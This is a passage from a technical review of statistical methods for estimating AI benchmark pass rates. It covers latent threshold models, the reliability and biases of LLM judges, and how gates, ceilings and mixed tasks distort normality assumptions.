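For a single component, logistic and normal errors give similar results. For example, an AI model might get a 5 on 40% of its outputs, a 4 on another 40% and a lower rating on the rest. If an improvement raises the share of 5s to 50%, the logistic version predicts that 85.7% of outputs will get at least a 4, and the normal version predicts 86.3%. The joint model uses normal errors mainly for convenience, because a multivariate normal distribution allows a different correlation for every pair of components.

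Pilditch tested the software on sets of about 200 tasks with ten attempts each. He ran all the attempts and noted when the software would have stopped if its target were a 97% interval no more than 5 points wide.

| Type of score | Attempts saved, average (range) | Quantity estimated | AI models and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 73% (59–84%) | Success rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on three sets of questions |
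| Rating from 0 to 10 | 75% (57–92%) | Most common rating | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks |
| Continuous | 95% (93–97%) | Mean score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same writing tasks |

The average score at the stopping point differed from the full result by 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. Pilditch concludes that evaluators who want to save runs should prefer ratings or continuous scores to pass/fail results. Threshold theory supports this in general, but the table does not measure the advantage, because the pass/fail runs used different AI models and tasks, and each type of score has a different estimand.

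For ratings, the software estimates the most common rating, which is of little use for a pass rate. The most common rating can be a 4 whether 55% or 85% of outputs reach a 4. The fitted model also provides the share above any cut-point, so a developer could change the software to stop when that share is precise enough. The intervals would also need checking, because in a simulation of the yes/no model, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Intervals that are too narrow make the software stop too early.

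### Applying the threshold model to the judge

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to study AI judges. Item response theory comes from educational testing and explains a student's answers by an unseen ability and the properties of each question. Here the output being graded replaces the student, and the grading prompt replaces the question. Seven AI judges rated the same outputs with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

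In their graded response model, the probability that prompt $p$ leads to a rating of at least $k$ for output $j$ is

$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \Lambda(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk}))$,

where $\theta_j$ is the quality of the output and $\beta_{pk}$ is a cut-point. This is also a threshold model, with latent score $\theta_j + \varepsilon/\alpha_p$, so a larger $\alpha_p$ means less noise. The four prompts share one quality score for each output but have their own noise levels and cut-points.

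Choi and colleagues summarise each judge by its reliability, the share of variation in the estimated qualities that is not estimation error. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable. For three criteria applied to chatbot conversations, reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a three-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further. This pattern is consistent with the best three categories keeping 81% of the information and the best five keeping 92%. A yes/no check of whether the conversation was understandable had a reliability of only 0.34 to 0.53.

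Highly reliable ratings can still be wrong, or change when the prompt changes slightly, and Choi and colleagues measure both problems separately from reliability. Judges of AI-generated images had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, yet they were more sensitive to small prompt changes than judges of text, and their ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings. Choi and colleagues also fit each criterion separately, so their results do not show whether an incoherent summary is also likely to be irrelevant. A composite pass rate depends on such relationships between criteria.

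Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, do connect two ratings of the same output, one from a person and one from an AI judge. Each rating follows an ordered logit with its own cut-points, and the two latent scores satisfy

$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$,

where $X$ contains features that may affect the judge differently, such as the length of the answer. After fitting the model to some outputs with human ratings, an analyst can predict how people would rate the others. With six judges and two benchmarks, the predictions agreed with human ratings better than the judges' original ratings did.

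The method uses the probability the judge assigns to each rating as well as its final rating. An output that gets a 4 with a 45% chance of a 5 is probably better, in the judge's assessment, than one that gets a 4 with a 45% chance of a 3. The probabilities recover some of the detail that a five-point scale discards, which could also make a joint model more precise. But the equation accounts for differences between human and judge ratings only through the listed features. If people notice an error that the judge misses and no feature captures, the predicted human rating will be wrong.

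### Separating quality from severity

A low rating can mean a poor output or a strict rater. Many-facet Rasch models, another family from educational testing, separate the two by giving each rater a severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit one to ratings of news summaries:

$\log \dfrac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$.

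Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to get a high rating on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the threshold for moving from rating $c$ to $c+1$. The equation compares neighbouring ratings, so it is not strictly a cut-point model, and its Rasch thresholds can be out of order. An ordered logit compares all ratings up to $k$ with all ratings above $k$, so its cut-points must increase.

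Seventeen open-weight AI judges rated 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues compared the qualities estimated from these ratings with those estimated from eight human raters' scores and found a rank correlation of 0.37. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the correlation was 0.69. They also calculated how far the ratings for each summary and dimension were from the statistical model's predictions, a measure they call residual hardness. The rank correlation between residual hardness for people and for AI judges was only 0.09 in both comparisons.

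All four dimensions share a single quality score, so a fluent summary that gets the facts wrong gets a middling $\theta_i$. Its high fluency ratings and low consistency ratings then count as prediction errors. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that large residuals may reflect structure missing from the model. For AI judges, consistency had the largest share of summaries above the judges' overall median for residual hardness, at 75%, compared with 51% for people. Some of this may be a real difference between factual accuracy and general quality. If the pass rule sets a minimum for each component, that difference can decide whether a summary passes.

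*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) provides evidence about the thresholds. Nine AI models read social media comments written by people and answered ten questions about how hateful each one was. The statistical model again assumed one underlying score. On a scale set by human raters, all nine AI models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they labelled comments as hateful more readily.

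Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose higher ratings. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84, which lowers a 50% chance to about 35%. The same change in odds would lower an 80% pass rate on a quality check to 68%. If AI judges of AI outputs behave similarly, cut-points depend on the judge and the prompt as well as the rubric, so an analyst should not reuse old cut-points after changing the judge or the prompt.

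The thresholds for three questions about the most extreme content were badly out of order, even though the AI models largely agreed on most questions. Good agreement between judges therefore does not show that they are using all the categories of a scale as intended.

### Biases in comparisons and ratings

Some leaderboards also ask a judge to choose the better of two answers. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) combine such choices with ratings in one likelihood, assuming that both reflect a single ability for each AI model. They add terms for the judge's biases and fit the statistical model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions. The last column below converts each bias into the chance that the answer it applies to beats an equally good one.

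| Property of the answer | Bias, log-odds (95% interval) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | −0.165 (−0.253 to −0.076) | 46% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 (0.058 to 0.268) | 54% |
| From an AI model in the judge's family | +0.411 (not given) | 60% |

The paper gives the upper limit for position as +0.076, almost certainly a misprint for −0.076, because the estimate lies halfway between −0.253 and −0.076. Katoch and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.337 in position bias between judges, which is hard to interpret because they describe GPT-4 as the judge.

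The estimate for family bias is the least certain. It has no uncertainty interval, and a judge that prefers models from its own developer may be biased or recognising better answers. Removing a bias in favour of those models should lower their estimated abilities, yet Katoch and colleagues report that the correction raised them the most. The other corrections may explain this, but the figure needs checking before anyone uses it to adjust a leaderboard.

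The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so about one pair of AI models in ten changed order. More comparisons of the same kind would not have resolved these disagreements, because a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias. A joint model fitted to a lenient judge's ratings has the same problem.

Katoch and colleagues also simulated leaderboards of 30 AI models with six ways of scheduling comparisons and three mixtures of comparisons and ratings. In almost every setting, their method needed fewer comparisons to recover the true ranking than ranking by raw win rates or average scores did. The advantage was largest when some models appeared much more often than others. They plot the reduction as curves but do not give a percentage. The 54% reduction they cite is from Chatbot Arena, which achieved it by choosing comparisons adaptively. Because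 win rates and average scores are weak baselines, the simulations do not show how much of the reduction comes from correcting the biases and how much simply from modelling ability.

### One ability and several components

Katoch and colleagues list the assumption of a single ability as a limitation. Under a composite pass rule, this assumption can hide large differences in pass rates between AI models. For example, two AI models might be scored on four independent yes/no criteria. The first meets each criterion 80% of the time. The second meets each of three criteria 95% of the time and the fourth 35% of the time. Both meet 3.2 criteria on average. A Rasch model with one ability per AI model estimates that ability from this total alone, so it would predict the same pass rate for both. But if an output must meet all four criteria to pass, the first model passes 41% of the time and the second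 30%.

In the simplest models, a single skill shared by all components also implies that every pair has the same correlation, but this assumption causes less error. Suppose again that each of four criteria is met by 80% of outputs, and that two of the latent scores have a correlation of 0.6 while the other pairs are uncorrelated. The true rate of passing all four is 45%. Spreading the same total correlation evenly, at 0.1 for each of the six pairs, gives 44%. For a rule that requires every component, a model like the one Hong and colleagues used for the composite outcome could therefore be good enough, as long as it lets the effect of AI differ between components.

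None of these models puts a continuous measurement, a rating and a yes/no check into one likelihood with a separate latent score for each. Pilditch's software accepts all three types of score but treats all scores within a set of tasks as the same type. For a rubric with several criteria, it can average the scores but not model them jointly. Katoch and colleagues combine two types of data, but both measure the same ability. None of the seven papers fits the joint model from clinical trials to the components of AI outputs.

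The laboratory trial would be a natural place to try it. Each core task could have its own latent score, with the recorded steps as cut-points and the correlations between the scores estimated from the data. The completion rate would then be the probability that all three scores exceed their final cut-points. This analysis would use the progress of everyone who failed as well as the nine people who succeeded. It would have to assume that the last step of a task depends on the same latent score as the earlier steps. On one task, the AI group led until the final step, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

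## How AI scores are distributed

Joint normality is an assumption about errors, the part of each component score that the statistical model's equations do not predict. On a benchmark, the relevant errors are one AI model's errors on all components together, across tasks and repeated runs, because the pass rate depends on their joint distribution. The formal tests address only how average scores vary from one AI model to another, which is a different question.

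Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested whether models' benchmark averages are normally distributed. The tests rejected normality for all 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU (5,452 models), for all 56 tasks of a text-embedding benchmark (263 models), and for 60 of 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards, where there were fewer scores and the tests had less power. Smola could still use the normal formula to predict a model's missing benchmark averages from the ones it already has, because the formula gives the best linear prediction whatever the shape of the distribution. A pass rate does depend on the shape, because two distributions with identical means and correlations can have different shares above a threshold.

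The tests are weak evidence about how a single model's errors are distributed, though. On a leaderboard with many weak models and a few strong ones, the distribution of average scores would be skewed even if each model's errors were normally distributed.

The type of component also affects which assumptions about the distribution the data can contradict. The shape of a continuous score is visible directly. For one AI model's ratings on an ordinal component, the cut-points can reproduce any share of ratings in each category, so many 5s are not evidence against a normal latent score. That evidence has to come from how the components vary together.

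### Zeros and full marks

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, plot the right kind of distribution, one model's scores over 9,045 questions. Each question asks for a list of three to ten facts. If the reference list has $n$ items, the model gives $m$, and $c$ of them are correct, the score is

$F_1 = \dfrac{2c}{n + m}$.

With five reference items and three answers, the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The score is nominally continuous, but it changes in large steps of 0.25, including the first step up from zero.

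Most models scored exactly zero on many questions and earned varying amounts of partial credit on the rest. The strongest models with reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, had peaks at both ends of the scale, so they tended to answer a question well or miss it entirely. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe these distributions without giving percentages.

They attribute the zeros to badly formatted lists, but their examples include another cause. When asked which Academy Awards *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won, Qwen 3.5 4B produced a correctly formatted list of three wrong awards. Missing knowledge is probably the more common problem for strong models. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6's average rose from 35% to 85%. A latent score that treats every zero as "very low quality" would combine formatting errors with missing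 knowledge, though the two have little to do with each other.

Scoring rules can create masses elsewhere on the scale. *SQBench* (2026) subtracts penalties for risky behaviour from a completion score, raises negative totals to zero, and counts a strict pass only at full marks. The strict pass rate is therefore the share of outputs with full marks. No output can score above this threshold, so a normal curve fitted directly to the scores has no data to fit there. *UniClawBench* (2026) adds up weighted checks and then applies hard caps, which can give outputs with quite different totals the same score in the middle of the scale.

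### Gates

Outputs that fail a gate, such as EverydayBench's file-format check, score zero on every component, which creates a mass at zero in each component's distribution. Huang and colleagues found that low-cost configurations lost more points than the others in every category, most of all through missing or wrongly formatted files. The share of outputs that fail the gate therefore probably differs between AI models, and an analyst cannot treat it as a constant of the benchmark.

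Other benchmarks for AI agents have similar rules:

- *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) has about two usability checks per task, and failing any of them sets the task score to zero. About 20 further items then add or subtract points, and a negative total also becomes zero. A zero can mean an unusable file, or a usable one in which the agent did more harm than good.
- *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) subtracts 0.1 to 0.3 for an ordinary failure in a web task and sets the score to zero for a fatal one. In its office tasks, an attempt too long for the judge to read drops out of the average altogether, so the recorded scores are not a complete sample.

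A gate makes unrelated components look correlated, and the apparent strength of the correlation depends on where one looks. Take the clarity ratings from the worked example (2% ones, 3% twos, 15% threes, 40% fours, 40% fives) and suppose that a second component has the same shares and is independent of the first. Now let a gate give 10% of outputs the lowest rating on both. An analyst who splits both ratings at the same point and calculates the correlation of the latent scores would get these results:

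| Split | Correlation implied by a normal model |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 or higher | 0.97 |
| 3 or lower against 4 or higher | 0.46 |
| 4 or lower against 5 | 0.10 |

A joint normal distribution has a single correlation for each pair of components at every level of quality. Fitting one to these ratings would give correlations that are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top.

### Ceilings

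As AI models improve, their scores cluster near the maximum. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had ten AI tutors each write 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments. They scored the feedback with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on human ratings. The tutors' average scores for content quality ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.4, so at most 6% of its feedback can have scored 90 or lower.

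When almost every output gets the top score on a component, the scores hardly vary, which hides the component's relationship with the others. Clarity had a correlation of only 0.10 with the other dimensions in its group, which Qian and colleagues attribute to modern models nearly always writing fluently. A polychoric correlation is meant to allow for such uneven distributions, but if only two outputs in 200 are unclear, the estimate depends on how those two scored on the other components.

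The components that decide the result can differ between models. The reviewer found at least one factual or contextual error in 39 of GPT-4.1 nano's 200 pieces of feedback and in one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If passing required error-free feedback, accuracy would strongly affect GPT-4.1 nano's pass rate but barely affect Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Mixed tasks and long tails

When differences between tasks account for most of the variance in a model's scores, as in L2-Bench, the shape of the score distribution mostly reflects the difficulty of the tasks the curators chose. The curators had no reason to choose tasks whose difficulties follow a bell curve.

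Benchmarks often mix several kinds of task. In ListQA, GPT-5.4 averaged 45% on questions that need a plain list and 25% on those that need details for each item. Formatting scores differed more between the two kinds of question. Qwen 3 Next 80B used the right format for 8% of the plain lists and 85% of the detailed ones, apparently because it added sub-items even when the question didn't call for them.

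The mixture can also differ between AI models. In the consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65 out of 100 on tasks where the agent must work out which quantities it needs, and 13 on tasks with a strict output structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, averaging 20 and 68. The two groups contain only 13 and 18 tasks, but the differences are large.

A mixture of groups is not always visible in a plot of scores. Two equally common groups of normally distributed scores with the same spread produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the means are closer, the plot has one broad hump that is flatter than a normal curve.

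Speedups and contest scores have the opposite problem, in that a few results are far above the rest. Dong and colleagues found that, on ALE-Bench, a logarithmic scale greatly reduced the influence of these outliers. Logarithms also suit speedups, because improvements to a program tend to multiply, but a run that produced no valid program has no speedup to take the logarithm of. On MLE-bench, even capping the scores did not solve the problem of outliers.

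### How AI judges use the scale

The scorer can also distort the distribution. Most evidence about AI judges comes from grading human work and may not apply to AI outputs, which are more uniformly fluent.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 6. The models' scores were 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for human scores. On average, the models gave 4.0 to essays that people rated 6 and 2.2 to essays that people rated 1.

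Some of that shrinkage would occur even with a perfect judge, because human scores contain error and some of the highest are high partly by chance. Comparing the overall spread of scores is fairer. Agreement between two human raters on these essays is about 0.75, so a judge that reported true quality without error would have a spread roughly $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ times that of the human scores. The typical model's spread was 0.62 times that of the human scores, which is more compression than error in the human scores would explain.

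Compression alone is consistent with a latent-variable threshold model, since it only moves the cut-points. The loss of detail is harder to repair, because when most essays receive one of three scores, no choice of cut-points can separate essays with the same score. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn new cut-points for the best model's scores. Agreement with people on the remaining essays was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 the model had reached without correction.

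The errors also depended on essay length. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.5 points higher than human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.8 points lower. Adding essay length to the average score of the three best models raised agreement to 0.76.

Newer judges may do better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached an agreement of 0.75 without correction, about the same as between people, but on only 50 essays.

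*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found the same avoidance of extreme scores when models rated drawings. Doctors ask patients to draw a clock as a test for cognitive impairment and score the result from 0 to 5. On 597 drawings chosen to represent all six scores about equally, models from three developers gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. Showing GPT-5 five scored examples at each level did not remove the effect. Image models trained on such drawings reproduced the human distribution, so the drawings contain enough information for a rater to use the whole scale.

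However, AI judges compress scores on some essay sets and not on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used two human raters so that essays the first rater scored too high or too low by chance would not bias the comparison. The first rater's scores sorted student essays into quality bands, and the second rater's scores served as the standard for the AI judges. Relative to that standard, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four essay sets. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse.

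There is less evidence about scores for AI work. The reviewer in Qian and colleagues' study gave averages in the 90s, so it did not generally avoid the top of the scale. Human experts do use the bottom of the scale, giving zeros in 171 of their 1,050 ratings in the consulting benchmark.

The size of a judge's errors can vary too. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models with three instructors on 1,200 students' answers. Agreement fell steadily from questions about simple commands to those about advanced system management. A set of scores that combines small errors on easy tasks with large errors on hard ones has heavier tails than a normal curve, even if the errors on each kind of task are normal.

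### One judge, several components

A judge that scores every component may let its general impression of the work influence each rating. This is called the halo effect, and it would make the component scores more correlated than the qualities they measure.

In August 2026 Sunkavalli reported a pre-registered audit of halo, with the hypotheses and most of the analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each rating from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli subtracted these predictions from the ratings and measured halo as the average correlation between the remainders for the five competencies.

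The AI judges averaged 0.264 and human raters 0.148, which just passed the registered test for more halo in AI judges. But the human figure came from English essays with a different rubric. Sunkavalli then had the AI judges score the same English essays as the people had and put everyone's ratings into one calibration:

| English essay set | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
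| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The direction reversed in the shared calibration. The people's ratings had not changed, but their halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 when calibrated separately to between 0.36 and 0.59. A measure that depends this much on the calibration cannot settle the matter, and Sunkavalli calls it unresolved. The second comparison was also not in the registered plan, and might never have been run if the first had come out the other way.

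In a further test, six of the judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of all five in one call, and median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Part of the correlation between components therefore depends on how the developer runs the judge.

Qian and colleagues found nearly the opposite of a halo effect in their trained AI reviewer. Its ratings of AI-written feedback had correlations near zero for most pairs of dimensions, while human ratings were more strongly correlated. However, the humans and the reviewer rated different sets of feedback, with 200 and 2,000 pieces respectively. The ceiling effects in the larger set would have lowered its correlations regardless of who did the scoring.

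Halo threatens joint normality less than a gate does, because it adds correlation, which the joint model estimates anyway. If the pass rate means the share of outputs that this judge would pass, the calculation should include the judge's halo. An analyst makes an error by applying correlations from a judge that scored all components in one call to a judge that scored each component separately, or by reading the pass rate as the share of outputs that human experts would accept.

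### Five criteria in the consulting benchmark

The best published correlations for AI work come from Asthana and colleagues, whose experts rated 210 reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

| | Data integrity | Analytical rigour | Relevance and focus | Execution precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical rigour | 0.62 | | | |
| Relevance and focus | 0.54 | 0.58 | | |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | |
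| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between criteria is 0.60. A single dimension of overall quality accounts for about 68% of the variance in this table, and a second accounts for about 14%. The second mostly separates getting the facts and calculations right from presenting them well. Asthana and colleagues suggest two or three underlying factors. One expert scored all five criteria for each report, so the expert's overall impression may have influenced every score and raised the correlations (a halo effect). Pooling three agents and 70 tasks of varying difficulty probably raised them too.

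A joint normal model could accommodate correlations of this size, but it would fit the zeros poorly. OpenAI's o3-deep-research received 35 zeros, seven on each criterion, and they all fell on the same seven reports, so those reports must have scored zero on every criterion. With 10% zeros on each criterion and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, a normal model would predict all five zeros on only about 1% of reports, or less than one report in 70.

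Asthana and colleagues take the even spread of zeros as a sign that o3 fails "proportionally rather than catastrophically", but the counts imply the opposite. The seven reports also passed almost none of their yes/no checks, and they may be the seven o3 reports that an AI classifier tagged as technical failures. Their scores look as if a gate had produced them, even though the experts rated each criterion separately.

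The other two agents failed less uniformly. Gemini's 21 reports with at least one zero averaged 3.5 zeros each, and Claude's 29 averaged 2.1. A single correlation estimated from all three agents would not describe any of them well at the lowest scores.

Asthana and colleagues also asked which single criterion kept a report from being accepted. To be accepted, a report had to pass 80% of its checks, average at least 2.5 on the ratings and have no zeros. Of the 210 reports, 59 passed enough checks, and 29 of those were accepted. Twelve of the other 30 had exactly one rating below 2, which was for execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three.

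They conclude that without these three criteria the benchmark would have wrongly accepted those 12 reports. This doesn't follow, because the acceptance rule doesn't require every rating to be at least 2. A report rated 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1 averages 2.6 and is accepted. There were also 13 reports with no rating below 2 that failed because their average was too low. Since the rule uses an average, different improvements could often have gotten the same report accepted, so no single criterion caused its rejection.

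The ban on zeros rejected no report that the other requirements would have accepted. Asthana and colleagues keep it as a safeguard for future data, but it can never change a verdict, because even the best possible ratings with one zero (0, 3, 3, 3 and 3) average 2.4, which is too low for acceptance. The ban affects only the separate score out of 100, so an analyst estimating the acceptance rate could leave the ban out.

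### What a transformation can mend

Any continuous score can be made normal. If $F(x)$ is the share of outputs scoring below $x$, the transformed score $\Phi^{-1}(F(x))$ follows a standard normal distribution. But the transformation works on one component at a time, so it does not change which outputs do badly on several components together. It also leaves tied scores tied.

| Departure from normality | Work behind the evidence | Can transforming single scores remove it? |
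|---|---|---|
| Long tails in speedups and contest scores | AI | Often, with a logarithm |
| Compressed ratings | Human | The cut-points absorb the change of scale, but the lost detail does not return |
| Scores crowded near a ceiling | AI | Only if they still differ from one another |
| Mass at zero or at full marks | AI | No, though a cut-point can represent it if all the tied outputs have the same cause |
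| Gate on all components | AI | No |
| Mixture of task types | AI | No, but adding the task type to the equations helps if someone has labelled it |
| Judge's errors larger on hard tasks | Human | No |

Even where a transformation works, it can remove the gain in precision for a single component. This happens when the transformation makes the observed scores exactly normal, because the fitted share above the threshold then equals the observed share. A logarithm keeps the gain if the analyst chooses it beforehand because speedups multiply. A curve estimated from earlier AI models' scores also keeps it, if the new model's scores have the same shape.

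## What a wrong normality assumption does to the pass rate, and the alternatives

Suppose a benchmark gives each output one continuous score, on a scale with no upper limit, and an output passes if it scores at least 85. AI model A delivers an unusable file on 20% of tasks and gets 0 for them. Its other scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 6. AI model B fails this gate on only 10% of tasks, but its other scores average 84, with the same standard deviation. The true pass rates are

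A: $0.8 \times \Phi(0.5) = 0.8 \times 0.69 = 55\%$

B: $0.9 \times \Phi(-0.17) = 0.9 \times 0.43 = 39\%$.

An analyst who fits one normal curve to all of an AI model's scores, zeros included, gets a different answer:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 35.6 | 25.8 |
| True pass rate | 55% | 39% |
| One normal curve for each AI model | 34% | 36% |
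| The same, with a shared standard deviation | 32% | 38% |
| Gate modelled separately | 55% | 39% |

Fitting normal curves erases A's 16-point lead and puts B slightly ahead. With only 77 tasks, either could come out ahead by chance, but more tasks would make the wrong order more certain. Giving A and B the same standard deviation, as the lupus model does for its two arms, makes the reversal worse.

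The zeros lower A's mean to well below the threshold and make the fitted curve six times as wide as it should be. The misfit is easy to see in a plot, because the curve puts 20% of A's outputs above 100, when about 2% score that high.

Rare zeros also distort the normal estimate. If A had delivered 76 usable outputs and one unusable one, the zero would lower that estimate from 69% to 56%, while the pass rate found by counting would fall by about one percentage point.

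### Modelling the gate separately

The remedy is to estimate the share of outputs that get through the gate, fit the normal curve only to those outputs, and multiply:

$p = q \times \Phi\left(\dfrac{\mu - c}{\sigma}\right)$,

where $q$ is the share that gets through, $c$ is the threshold, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the scores of those outputs. The multiplication is valid even if hard tasks cause both gate failures and low scores, because the second factor applies only to outputs that got through.

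Wason and Seaman's augmented binary method has the same structure, with a normal curve for tumour shrinkage and separate probabilities for other kinds of failure. But the single-visit version that McMenamin and colleagues used for comparison in the lupus trial fits the normal curve to every patient. If this version were applied to the benchmark with the zeros left in, it would penalise each gate failure twice and estimate pass rates of 27% for A and 32% for B.

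Part of the gain in precision disappears, because the gate is a yes/no result with nothing finer behind it. The variance of the two-part estimate is

$\dfrac{r^2 q(1-q) + q\,\phi(z)^2(1 + z^2/2)}{n}$,

where $z = (\mu - c)/\sigma$ and $r = \Phi(z)$. Compared with counting passes, the relative precision is 1.31 for A and 1.50 for B. With 77 tasks, A's standard error falls from 5.7 points to 4.9.

### Ordinal components and the latent correlation

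Assuming the wrong latent distribution does less harm to ratings, because the cut-points adjust to match the share of outputs at each rating. Errors come from how the components combine.

In this example, an output has four ratings and passes if each is at least a 4. A gate gives 10% of outputs the lowest rating on every component. Among the rest, 80% reach a 4 on any one component, independently of the others, so the true pass rate is $0.9 \times 0.8^4 = 37\%$. A normal model with a correlation of 0.46 between every pair matches the pass rates for each component (72%) and each pair (58%), but predicts that 42% of outputs pass all four. It spreads the overlap between failures over all levels of quality, whereas here a small group of outputs fails everything and the other failures are independent. Removing the gate failures first, as before, gives the correct pass rate.

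In related work, psychologists have studied how well the polychoric correlation recovers the correlation between two latent scores. *Asymptotic Robustness Study of the Polychoric Correlation Estimation* (Jin and Yang-Wallentin, 2016) calculates the value the usual estimate approaches as the sample grows if the latent scores are not normal. The table shows the error for a true correlation of 0.4.

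| True latent distribution | Three categories each | Five categories each |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric with heavy tails (t distribution) | under 5% | under 5% |
| Skew-normal, the more skewed cases | often more than 25% too low | up to 15% too low |
| Pareto (a long upper tail, as in incomes) | 47% too low | 36% too low |

Skew is therefore much more harmful than heavy tails, and coarse scales increase the harm. The skew-normal cases are not extreme, since the skewness of that distribution never reaches 1.

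These errors look alarming, but most of them do not reach the pass rate. Jin and Yang-Wallentin also report a fit index, the RMSEA, which measures how far the fitted table is from the true one. They warn that it can be misleadingly good, staying just under 0.05 in a case where the correlation was almost 20% too low. For someone who wants the latent correlation, that is a serious problem. A pass rate on two ratings, however, is a sum of cells in the table, so a close fit to the table is what matters. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the error in the probability of any set of cells is at most

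$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{RMSEA} \times \sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}$.

In the Pareto case with three categories, the estimated correlation is 0.21 instead of 0.40. The RMSEA is 0.04 with 3 degrees of freedom, so the model's pass rate can be off by at most about 4 percentage points for any pass rule based on the two ratings.

This protection ends when an analyst estimates the correlation from one set of scores and applies it to another. Foldnes and Grønneberg (2019), in *Pernicious Polychorics*, found that the bias depends strongly on where the cut-points fall. A correlation estimated from weak AI models, whose ratings are mostly 2s and 3s, may therefore be wrong for a strong model rated mostly 4s and 5s, even if the latent relationship is the same.

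### What the data can say without normality

Without assuming normality, an analyst may learn almost nothing about the latent correlation from ordinal data. Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes (2020) prove this for two yes/no components in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data*. If all four combinations of results occur, the data are consistent with any latent correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

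Their proof can be pictured on a plot of the two latent scores with both cut-points at zero. Outputs that pass both checks are at $(a, a)$, those that fail both are at $(-a, -a)$, and those with mixed results are at $(b, -b)$ and $(-b, b)$. The correlation is near 1 when $a$ is much larger than $b$, because the points then lie close to a rising line, and near −1 when $b$ is much larger. No output changes category as $a$ and $b$ vary, so the observed table stays the same.

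If we assume that each latent score is normal by itself, but assume nothing about how the scores are related, we can narrow their correlation only to an interval. This approach is called partial identification. With both cut-points at the median, the interval is at least 0.67 wide. With both 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, its width is close to 2, which covers nearly every possible correlation.

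Adding rating categories narrows the intervals for the latent correlation only slowly. Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, extended the calculation to ratings and found that the intervals were still too wide to be useful with ten categories. The correlation between a rating and an observed continuous score also remains uncertain. For 25 personality questions on a six-point scale, the answers of 2,236 people did not determine even the sign of most latent correlations.

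The pass rate of a single AI model doesn't have this problem, because the observed table shows how often outputs pass both components. Assuming joint normality gives the analyst extra precision, and the width of these intervals shows how much the assumption contributes to any estimated correlation.

### Testing for latent normality

The normal model can exactly fit any single yes/no component and any two-by-two table, so you can't detect a wrong latent shape from either. Three yes/no components are enough for a test, because they have seven free probabilities and the model has only six parameters. With four, there are fifteen probabilities and ten parameters.

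An observed continuous score also lets an analyst test the normality assumption. Under joint normality, the chance of passing a yes/no check at a given score $x$ must follow the curve $\Phi(a + bx)$. The analyst can group the outputs by score and plot the share of each group that passes the check. If the share levels off at 90% however high the score, something else is probably also causing failures.

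For two ordinal components, Kampen and Weeren (2016), in *A recommendation for applied researchers to substantiate the claim that ordinal variables*, recommend a chi-squared test that compares the observed table with the fitted one:

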